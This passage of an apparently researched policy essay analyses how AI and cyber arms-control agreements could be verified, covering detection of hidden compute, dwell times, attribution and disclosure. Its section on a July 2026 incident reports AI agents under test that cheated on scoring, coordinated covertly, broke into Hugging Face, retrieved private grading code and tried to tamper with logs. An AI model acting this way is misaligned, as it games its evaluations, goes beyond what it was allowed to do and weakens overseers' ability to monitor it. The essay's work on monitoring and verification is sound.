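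Evaluators who work inside a company are better placed to see such models. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. If an ability doubles every three months, it grows by about 40% during a six-week delay.

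Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they assess. An arms control agreement would also need evaluators whom both sides accept, and China would probably not accept an American nonprofit's assessment of an American company. The United States could offer Chinese experts similar access to its laboratories in exchange for access to China's, but each side would risk exposing its most valuable commercial secrets to the other.

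### The dispute over sudden jumps

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz (November 2026), an AI commentator, agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to that doubt. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they could finish the games. ARC Prize describes a nearly binary pattern in which, once a model grasps a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. Scores for an ability like that can stay near zero until shortly before they become very high.

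But part of the jump came from how the test was run. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, but with better settings it could already score 38.3% on the public games in July. A verifier who used those settings would have had about two months' notice that the ability was developing. Tests that give credit for partial progress also help. METR has scored difficult research tasks by the number of milestones a model reaches, so a model that never finishes a task can still show improvement.

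Biology is harder to test than puzzle games. Nobody can safely check whether a model's design for a novel weapon works, so testers rely on related tasks, and by definition they have no example of a novel weapon. In Bova and colleagues' terms, the higher threshold probably lies where coverage is thin. Experiments with people give stronger evidence but take longer. "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found that AI help made no significant difference to how many of 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. By the time the result came out, the models in the trial were more than half a year old.

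Mowshowitz's doubt therefore seems justified for the higher biology threshold, but less so for abilities that testers can score in small steps. A developer could respond by setting the alarm to trigger well below the capability level it is worried about, but this would cause more false alarms and delay more releases.

### Military AI

Testing is least conclusive for AI in weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked alike, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. They used a detector to measure the warheads' different neutron signatures. The reading remained useful after the inspectors left because turning one missile into the other required physical work.

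An army can load new software into a drone minutes after an inspection. Attestation, in which a chip reports what software is running, could show that the approved version is still in place, but only if the rival trusts the chip and the army lets its weapons report their status. Even if the model hasn't changed, inspectors have nothing comparable to a neutron reading, because experts have no agreed way to infer from a model's files how it will behave in a crisis. Simulations give some indication. Fujimoto and Benz cite one in which five language models played national decision-makers and all escalated, sometimes abruptly. But a model that recognized that it was in a simulation might behave differently in a war.

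Help Net Security suggests first limiting the computing resources that each country devotes to military AI, since these can be measured. That would limit the scale of a program without revealing what any particular weapon will do. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, in which governments share information about their military AI research without agreeing to limits. These exchanges require less verification, but a government would have little means of checking what the other side told it.

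## Detecting cyber capabilities and attacks

Verifying a ban on certain cyber operations requires different evidence from verifying a limit on AI training, because an attacker can work with a small staff and ordinary computers. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner didn't intend, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. A patch is the software maker's correction, which protects only the computers that have it installed. An intrusion is unauthorized access to a computer or network. Attribution means working out who was responsible, and a verifier needs it because an intrusion breaks an agreement only if one of the parties carried out or supported the intrusion.

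### Weapons that can be tested in private

Nuclear bomb tests send seismic waves around the world, but a state can test a cyber exploit without anyone outside the room detecting it. It can install a copy of the target software on a computer with no internet connection and try the exploit as often as it likes. The finished exploit is a file that fits on a memory stick, and a copy works as well as the original.

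Attacks on industrial machinery are a partial exception, because a realistic rehearsal may require the same equipment as the target. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, on centrifuges of the same type. The report came after the damage was done and half a year after security researchers had begun studying the program. Purchases of industrial equipment could in principle give warning, but utilities, manufacturers and universities buy it too.

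Attackers and defenders also use the same tools. Companies hire specialists to break into their networks and report the weak points. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the AI hacking software now used in attacks was originally designed for such authorized tests. A ban on possessing this software would take it away from defenders too.

Inspecting a stock of exploits could ruin it. An exploit works best while the software's maker is unaware of the flaw, and an inspector who saw it could arrange for a patch, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. The conflict between transparency and security that complicates data center inspections is therefore most severe for exploits. If a state instead promised to delete its exploits, inspectors could not tell whether it had kept copies.

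### What is visible before an attack

AI developers' tests of their models' hacking ability give some of the earliest public warning. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on September 1 that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities at first. Defenders can learn from such an announcement that an ability exists and that others may soon have it, but not what any government plans to do. A state building a hacking model in secret would not announce it.

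A company that runs a model for its customers can also see what they ask it to do. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and warned the organizations affected. In November it published its findings, concluding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organizations, a few of them successfully. Unlike most cyber sensors, misuse logs record the attacker's preparations rather than the victim's losses. But they cover only customers who use the company's own service. Martin reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attackers now combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An open model can run on the attacker's own machines, where no provider keeps a log, and a reseller hides the real customer.

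Attackers often scan networks to find vulnerable computers. Security companies run sensors across the internet that record this probing, and some researchers set up decoy servers that are vulnerable on purpose. A decoy has no legitimate users, so almost any contact with it is suspicious, though some comes from researchers running their own scans. Decoys are good at revealing when somebody has begun to exploit a particular flaw on a wide scale, but they may miss an attack aimed at a single target, such as one ministry.

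### How long intruders go unnoticed

Once an intruder is inside a network, detection depends on software that flags unusual behavior and analysts who check the alarms. Suppose a large company's systems log 100 million events a day and the software wrongly flags one in a million. That produces 100 false alarms a day, which take 50 hours to check at half an hour each. An intruder who sets off few alarms can go unnoticed if the analysts don't have time to check them all.

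Dwell time is the number of days between an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) calculates it from investigations that the security firm, part of Google, carried out in 2025:

| Type of intrusion | Time undetected |
|---|---|
| All investigations | 14 days (median), up from 11 in 2024 |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers hired under false identities | 122 days (median) |
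| Cases involving the backdoor program BRICKSTORM | 393 days (average) |

The increase in dwell time from 11 to 14 days probably has more to do with a rise in espionage and North Korean cases than with slower defenders. The figures exclude undetected intrusions, so true dwell times are presumably longer, especially for the most skilled groups.

Organizations found the first evidence of an attack themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outsider told them in 34% of cases, and the attacker told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the attacker was the first to tell the victim 44% of the time. Hearing from the attacker gives the victim no lead time, because the harm has already happened.

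Long dwell times also lead to lost evidence. Many organizations keep their logs for 90 days. If such an organization finds an intruder on day 393, it has lost the records of the first 303 days, including those that would show how the intruder got in. A verifier may therefore be certain that a violation occurred without knowing who was responsible or how extensive it was.

How much a late discovery matters depends on what the intruder wants. A spy can start copying files soon after getting in, so an alarm on day 122 comes too late to protect most of them. A saboteur may keep access for years before doing any damage. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis. Detection took years but still gave some warning, because the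 sabotage had not happened.

Criminals leave defenders much less time. Some groups specialize in breaking in and pass their access to others who do the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median time between break-in and hand-off at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The time to harm may be longer, because the second group may wait before acting, but defenders can no longer count on several quiet hours after a minor alarm.

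### Exploits that arrive before the patch

Attackers may also exploit a flaw before defenders can fix it. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. The mean alone doesn't establish the post's inference that this happens "routinely", because a few flaws exploited long before their patches can pull it down. If attackers exploited nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would also be −7. The mean also excludes flaws that were never exploited, which are the majority.

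Even an early patch gives no protection until people install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw for which the US National Security Agency had built a secret exploit. Hackers who had stolen the exploit published it in April. WannaCry, a program that used it, began to spread 59 days after the patch was released. That was enough time to install the patch, but many users had not done so, and WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

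### Finding out who did it

Attribution draws on forensic evidence, such as the attacker's code, the servers that controlled it, and the hours at which its operators worked. Governments add intercepted messages and informants. The table gives the time that the US government took to name those responsible for five well-known attacks:

| Attack | Discovery or first damage | The US government publicly blames | Delay |
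|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | North Korea, December 19, 2014 | 25 days |
| Ukraine's power grid | December 23, 2015 | Russian military intelligence, October 2020 | Nearly 5 years |
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | North Korea, December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya, a destructive program | June 27, 2017 | Russian military, February 15, 2018 | Over 7 months |
| SolarWinds, an espionage campaign | December 2020 | Russian foreign intelligence, April 15, 2021 | 4 months |

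Governments often know who carried out an attack before they say so publicly. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the attack on the grid, and private analysts linked the attack to a known Russian group within weeks. The American date is the date of a criminal indictment, which needs stronger evidence than a military decision would. But a verifier that wants other countries to support penalties has to show them evidence, and much of the best evidence comes from sources that an intelligence agency won't reveal. Some security researchers doubted the finding on Sony for this reason.

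Attackers can also plant false evidence. In February 2018 a destructive program disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of its code resembled North Korean work, but the security firm Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged the resemblance. American prosecutors later charged Russian officers over the attack.

AI may make attribution harder. According to an FBI warning that Martin cites, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the AI hacking framework that attracted the most attention in November. If many groups run the same software, analysts can identify the tool from its traces but not who used it. Analysts have also relied on a human operator's style and working hours, but these clues disappear when an agent does most of the work.

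### A break-in that began in a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human had ordered them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unauthorized message board and spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats.

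According to METR's full report (August 2026), about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored. On July 19, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026).

OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, and on August 26 it conceded in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That implies that a person or system had recorded signs of trouble while there was still time to act. OpenAI owned the computers and could read the agents' messages, which is better access than most verifiers will ever have, yet the activity continued for days. A daily review would have missed the first four hours. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, so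 a monitor would need records that the agents could not reach.

Reconstructing the events took longer. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the report excerpt in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their findings appeared seven weeks after the activity began. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

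The case also complicates attribution. A victim who correctly traced the intrusion to an American company's computers might have concluded that the company or its government had ordered it. An agreement on cyber conduct would have to specify whether a state is responsible for what a company's agents do unprompted, and how quickly the state must report such an event to the other side.

### The PHP flaws

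PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2024 security researchers found several bugs in PHP, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers knew of the problem. In 2026, the security firm Calif used AI to build working exploits and reported them to the foundation that maintains PHP.

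The patch for the PHP2Shell flaws came out on October 21, after word of them had leaked. Sensors had recorded the first attempts at exploitation four days earlier, on October 17, and mass activity followed soon after the patch (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had seen mass break-ins (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

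A count of attempts is therefore a poor measure of harm. The more serious report came on October 28. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, describes just 24 compromised firewalls and blames hackers linked to China. If that is right, the attack that mattered most to governments was nearly invisible among millions of harmless probes.

By December some people wondered whether defenders had overreacted. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks this about all of October, which some had called "Black October". The precautions were disruptive, since Japanese banks went offline and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites for a time. The small number of victims is weak evidence of a false alarm, because the precautions and the patch were meant to keep that number low. Better evidence comes from the German cybersecurity agency, which found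 the flaws harder to exploit than expected. The danger was real but probably smaller than the first warnings implied.

The main missed opportunity was the two years before the patch. The maintainers had a warning in 2024 and classified it as harmless, which was reasonable given what was known then. Because of AI, such judgments now go out of date sooner. Software makers have long lists of known bugs that they judged unexploitable, and each new model may make some of them exploitable.

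### A rise in attacks that took two months to confirm

Warnings about AI-assisted attacks came well before the attacks. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, said that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. On August 27 more than 100 companies wrote that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). On September 22, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but attacks had still not risen comparably.

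*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced it had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. Victims in several sectors had reported incidents, and the agency recognized a common pattern of automated attempts on internet-facing systems "in quick succession". Some attempts caused downtime or gave attackers a foothold. Individual victims could notice an attack within hours, but the NCSC took roughly two to three months to recognize the trend and announce it.

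Figures from Japan support the NCSC's account. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's "Double Trouble" (November 2026). October's daily rate was about eight times the spring's. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count alone doesn't show how many.

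According to the NCSC, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The software is also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, but the agency warned that this could change if the next versions are built for stealth. Nuclear monitoring differs because the seismic waves from an explosion follow from physics, whereas programmers can redesign an AI attacker to make less noise.

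### Weaknesses in encryption

The cryptographic findings of 2026 gave defenders more time than any of the other cases, but only because the discoverers chose to disclose them. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public.

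Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave a public hint on July 28, four months before the official warning. It described how one of the company's models had improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, although neither result affected systems in use. The official warning came on December 2, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the advisory and the reactions to it, including British confirmation that the discovery was real.

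Defenders still don't know exactly what to replace. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption, is affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (Bloomingbit, December 2026, "FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048..."). Both can be true, because a method may need replacing before anyone can break it in practice. Secrecy about the findings slows attackers, but it also makes it harder for defenders to decide what to fix first.

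Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, at most about seven months after the announcement. The US government as a whole has until 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved that deadline up from 2035.

For some secrets even seven months is too slow. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca reduced this problem to a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years until the switch is complete, and *z* the years until an adversary can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed if

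*x* + *y* > *z*

If a ministry's messages must stay secret for 15 years and switching to a new encryption method takes four, the messages are safe only if no adversary can break the old method for 19 years. Switching in seven months would reduce this to a little under 16 years, so most of the exposure comes from how long the messages must stay secret.

A verifier could not have detected these discoveries from outside. They left no trace on anyone's network, and even using them might leave none, because an eavesdropper can decrypt copied messages without entering the victim's computers. Germany never established during the Second World War that Britain was reading its Enigma messages, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too, and a government that did would have strong reason to keep them secret.

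### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

The best-known attempt to limit cyber conduct between rivals is a pledge that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on September 25, 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge included no inspections, data exchange or agreed test of compliance. American companies that were hacking victims, and the security firms they hired, did the monitoring.

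Early reports from security firms differed. In October 2015 CrowdStrike said it had blocked intrusions by hackers linked to China at seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, the first on the day after the pledge. In June 2016 FireEye reported that successful intrusions by the 72 China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years.

FireEye's figures also cast doubt on whether the pledge caused the fall, which had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and in 2015 the US government was threatening sanctions. Xi was meanwhile reorganizing the armed forces and trying to stop officers from hacking for private profit. The pledge may have confirmed a change already under way.

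The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Many analysts think the work moved from military units to China's Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were more skilled. Observers count only the intrusions they detect, so a change in the detection rate looks like a change in behavior. If detected intrusions fell by 90% while the chance of detecting each one halved, the true fall was 80%. If that chance fell to a tenth of its earlier level, intrusions did not fall. FireEye had no independent measure of the intrusions it missed. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely in so short a time, and American officials also thought activity had declined, so the most plausible reading is that intrusions did fall, but by less than 90%.

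Proving a violation was harder still, because the pledge banned spying for commercial advantage but not for national security, and a stolen aircraft design can help both a manufacturer and an air force. To show a breach, the United States had to trace the stolen data to a Chinese company that profited from it. In April 2016 Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of the NSA, told senators that Chinese operations against American companies continued, but that it was an open question whether the Chinese government passed the results to Chinese firms.

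In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although he also said that attacks had dropped dramatically after it. The following month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign that had continued into that year. Washington had taken about three years after the agreement to make an open accusation. Why attacks dropped matters less to a verifier, who judges compliance by conduct, than to a government deciding whether another pledge is worth negotiating.

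Broader norms have a weaker record. On December 23, 2015, the UN General Assembly endorsed voluntary norms, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure. That same day, the attack on Ukraine's grid cut power to about 225,000 customers.

### Can limits on cyber operations be verified?

Skeptics argue that cyber arms control cannot work because there is nothing to count. The political scientist Joseph Nye wrote in 2017 that it would be virtually impossible to verify that a state had no stockpile, and that a state could quickly rebuild one anyway. He added that whether a program is a weapon may depend on the user's intention. The skeptics' case is stronger because attributing an attack can take years, and because a government can easily work through criminals or contractors and deny involvement. An honest state might therefore give up an advantage that its rival secretly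 kept.

Nye proposed restricting attacks on certain civilian targets instead of restricting weapons. A verifier would then look for the effects of an attack, such as a blackout or a hospital system failure, which are hard to conceal. Each side can monitor its own territory, so neither has to let in the other's inspectors or reveal an exploit. In this respect, a rule about targets is more like arms control verified by satellite than like nuclear safeguards.

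This reply refutes the claim that no cyber limit can be verified, but the evidence usually arrives after the harm, so in Daley's terms it is information and not a warning. This kind of verification also works best for large, destructive attacks. A rule against placing hidden access in a power grid would give more time to detect a violation before an attack, as Volt Typhoon's five years of hidden access show, but an intruder who is only spying can look the same as one preparing sabotage. The parties could avoid arguing over intentions by banning any unauthorized access to a short list of systems, such as grid controls or the networks that command nuclear weapons. Both governments would then have to stop spying on those systems, which both may be unwilling to do.

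AI weakens one part of the skeptics' argument, because training a frontier model for hacking takes thousands of chips, which a verifier can look for. For a while, the most advanced cyber capabilities may therefore be easier to monitor during development than any earlier ones were. This advantage ends once the model is trained, and it shrinks each year as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

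## Estimating how much warning the signals give

A verifier may have a satellite image showing a warm roof, an unusual electricity bill and a rumor about chip deliveries, none of which proves much alone. It needs to combine these into a single probability that a violation is under way in order to decide whether to act. It also needs to estimate how early such evidence is likely to appear, so that it can judge whether its monitoring is good enough.

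### Combining signals

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the signal if the site is illicit ÷ chance of the signal if it is harmless

Suppose a factory initially has a 1% chance of hiding an AI cluster, or odds of 1 to 99. Utility records then show steady power use day and night, which would be true of 80% of hidden clusters and 4% of similar factories. This pattern is 20 times as likely if the factory is hiding a cluster, so the odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. Customs records then link the site to a shipment of AI servers, which would be true of 30% of hidden clusters and 1% of factories. That link is 30 times as likely if there is a hidden cluster, so the odds rise to 600 to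 99, or 86%. The customs records alone would have raised the probability to only 23%.

Multiplying is valid only if the second signal adds new information. A thermal image would add little to evidence of steady power use because, as with the cryptocurrency mines described earlier, nearly every site that draws steady power is also steadily warm. If the analyst used a thermal image instead of the customs records, it might also show heat at 80% of clusters and 4% of factories, a ratio of 20. But if it shows heat at 98% of clusters and 90% of factories among sites already known to draw steady power, the ratio for those sites is only 1.09. The probability then rises from 17% to 18%, not to the 80% the analyst would get by multiplying by 20 again.

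Human sources can cause a larger error. Suppose three allied agencies each report a hidden cluster, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the reports are independent, together they raise a 1% suspicion to 91%. If all three agencies heard the story from the same defector, the reports count as one and raise it only to 9%. The mistake is easy to make because agencies often conceal their sources even from allies.

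Two measurements of the same thing can still be useful if the difference between them is informative. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes a case from British Columbia, where illegal cannabis farms were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. The utility compared the power entering neighborhood lines with the total on its customers' meters, and any gap showed roughly where somebody was taking power. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

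Finding nothing is also evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden project. If satellites would detect such a project half the time, an empty search has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers a 20% probability that the project exists to 11%. If they would detect it only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to 19%.

### A constant rate of detection

The simplest model of how soon evidence arrives gives a hidden project the same small chance of exposure every day. The chance that monitors have exposed it by time *t* is then

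P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*kt*)

where *k* is the detection rate. If the chance is 50% in one year, *k* is 0.69 a year, and each further year halves the chance that the project is still secret. Rates for independent methods add up. Satellites and informants that each have a 30% chance a year would together have a 51% chance.

For random inspections, the detection rate *k* is the number of inspections a year multiplied by the share of candidate sites that are illicit. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask the consumption of a 16-chip cluster. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would take about 131 such clusters. At 2,649 inspections a year, *k* is 1.48, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so this number is feasible.

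That calculation assumes that an inspector recognizes every cluster and that the power data are accurate. Both assumptions are plausible when a government is looking for private violators on its own territory. But a state hiding its own cluster could falsify the meter readings and refuse the visits, and nobody has measured *k* for that case.

### A worked case

The following example uses the size of the hidden Chinese project in one branch of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. It rests on five assumptions:

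- The project has 500,000 H100e.
- The chips run at 40% of full speed, so they complete about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
- The forbidden model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 30 times as much as the training run in the earlier examples.
- Construction takes 18 months, slightly less than the 20 months at Huawei's Horinger campus.
- Monitoring has a 50% chance per year of exposing the project, and the rate never changes. This figure is a guess.

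The run takes 58 days, and the chance of exposure in that time is 1 − 0.5^(58/365), or about 10%. Over the 18 months of construction, the chance is 1 − 0.5^1.5, or about 65%. The chance of exposure across both phases is 68%, so watching the run as well as the construction adds less than four percentage points.

If confirming an alarm and acting on it take 60 days, as in the first lead-time example, any alarm during a 58-day run comes too late, so all the usable warning in this case comes from the build-up.

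The real difference is probably larger, because a verifier has more to look for during construction. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so this project would need about 650 megawatts. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to power a hidden site without the grid if it could build several such reactors and get them to the site unnoticed.

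### Changing the assumptions

In the table below, an alarm is "in time" if it comes at least 60 days before the run ends:

| Cluster (H100e) | Chance of exposure per year | Length of run | Any alarm during the run | In time, if the chips are already installed | In time, if 18 months of construction come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% | 4 years | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 289 days | 42% | 35% | 77% |
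| 500,000 | 20% | 58 days | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| 500,000 | 50% | 58 days | 10% | 0% | 65% |
| 500,000 | 90% | 58 days | 31% | 0% | 97% |
| 2.8 million | 50% | 10 days | 2% | 0% | 61% |

The rows for small clusters are too optimistic, because small clusters are harder to find. If the detection rate is instead proportional to the number of chips, a cluster a fifth the size takes five times as long to finish the run but is a fifth as likely to be exposed each day. These effects cancel, so the chance of catching the run is 10% at any size. But under this assumption the chance of catching the construction of a 100,000-chip cluster falls from 65% to 19%, so a cheat who is willing to wait has good reason to build a smaller cluster.

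Patience has a limit, because a slow run can finish after a competitor's later run on better chips. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates *T* is about four and a half months, so a cheat aiming for 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 210,000 H100e. Under an agreement that slowed all three, Parshall puts *T* at about two years, and 39,000 would be enough. (Parshall gives 20,000, assuming less precise arithmetic that doubles each chip's speed.) An agreement that slows AI therefore also lets a cheat reach the same target with a smaller cluster.

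Chips that a state installed before the agreement remove most of the warning. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, more than the cluster in the worked case contains. These chips are presumably scattered among many owners, and a government would have to gather them. If it gathered them and converted a factory in 122 days, as xAI did in Memphis, the chance of an alarm in time would be 20%. A verifier that starts looking only when the agreement takes effect could miss this build-up altogether.

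The constant rate is doubtful because projects differ in how well they hide. Suppose half have an 80% chance of exposure each year and half have a 20% chance. The average in the first year is 50%, as before. But by the second year most of the poorly hidden projects have been exposed, and the chance of exposing a surviving project falls to 32%. Several years without an exposure may therefore mean either that nobody is cheating or that the remaining projects are well hidden.

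### Why a hidden project might need a decade

Finishing one large model is different from gaining a decisive lead over rivals who have far more chips. The AI Futures Project assumes that about half of the 200 million H100e in *Plan A*'s 2029 are used for AI research and development. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e would have 1/200 of that computing power. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a hidden effort would need "somewhere north of a decade" for AI to improve itself enough to give its owner a decisive advantage.

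One reader of the scenario questioned this estimate because the pause begins in 2030, about a year before open competition would have produced superintelligence, yet the hidden project seems to need until about 2044. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little of it. Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven research about five times faster. If the same rule holds in reverse, having 200 times less compute slows research about fortyfold, so one year of work would take about 40 years. The scenario gives the hidden project only 14 years, presumably in part because it lets the project benefit from other people's discoveries.

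A long breakout time makes up for weak monitoring. One critic of the plan, discussing a world that had dismantled its chip industry, put the chance that espionage would uncover a hidden project at more than 70%. Spread over ten years, a 70% chance is 11% a year. At that rate, monitors would have a 2% chance of catching the 58-day run and a 17% chance of catching the construction needed for it. The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on which danger the agreement is meant to prevent.

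#### Leakage of algorithms

*Plan A* requires companies to publish their research, so a hidden project can read it. This is one reason the plan lets AI advance mainly through more chips, which don't leak, and holds back new algorithms. How well that works matters a great deal. Suppose the hidden project faces ten years of work at its starting efficiency, and published methods then raise its efficiency by a fixed percentage each year:

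| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time needed | Exposed first, at 50% a year | Exposed first, at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 99.9% | 89% |
| 10% | 7.0 years | 99% | 79% |
| 50% | 4.0 years | 94% | 59% |
| 183% (compute needed halves every 8 months) | 2.3 years | 80% | 41% |

The 50% row uses the rate Parshall assumes under a strict agreement. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a decade probably already includes some leakage, so the table shows how much the estimate changes with the rate rather than correcting it.

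Some critics want to ban publication of AI research. One fears that researchers will find a method so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that counting chips would then give no warning. Another commenter doubts this, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large scale. Even with a ban, the American and Chinese governments would learn of the new method if their officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the first critic proposes, and they are the parties best able to build a hidden cluster.

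Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as ordinary progress reduces the compute needed for a violation, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail, before chip tracking and the monitoring of declared sites.

#### The starting point

A hidden project begins with whatever models existed when the agreement took effect. If the open frontier was a year from superintelligence and the hidden project works ten times more slowly, it needs ten years. If the frontier was three months away, it needs two and a half years. In that case, the project would also have copies of models that can do much of the research. Waiting for clearer proof of danger before signing therefore shortens the warning afterward, even if the monitoring is equally good.

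#### Chip wear

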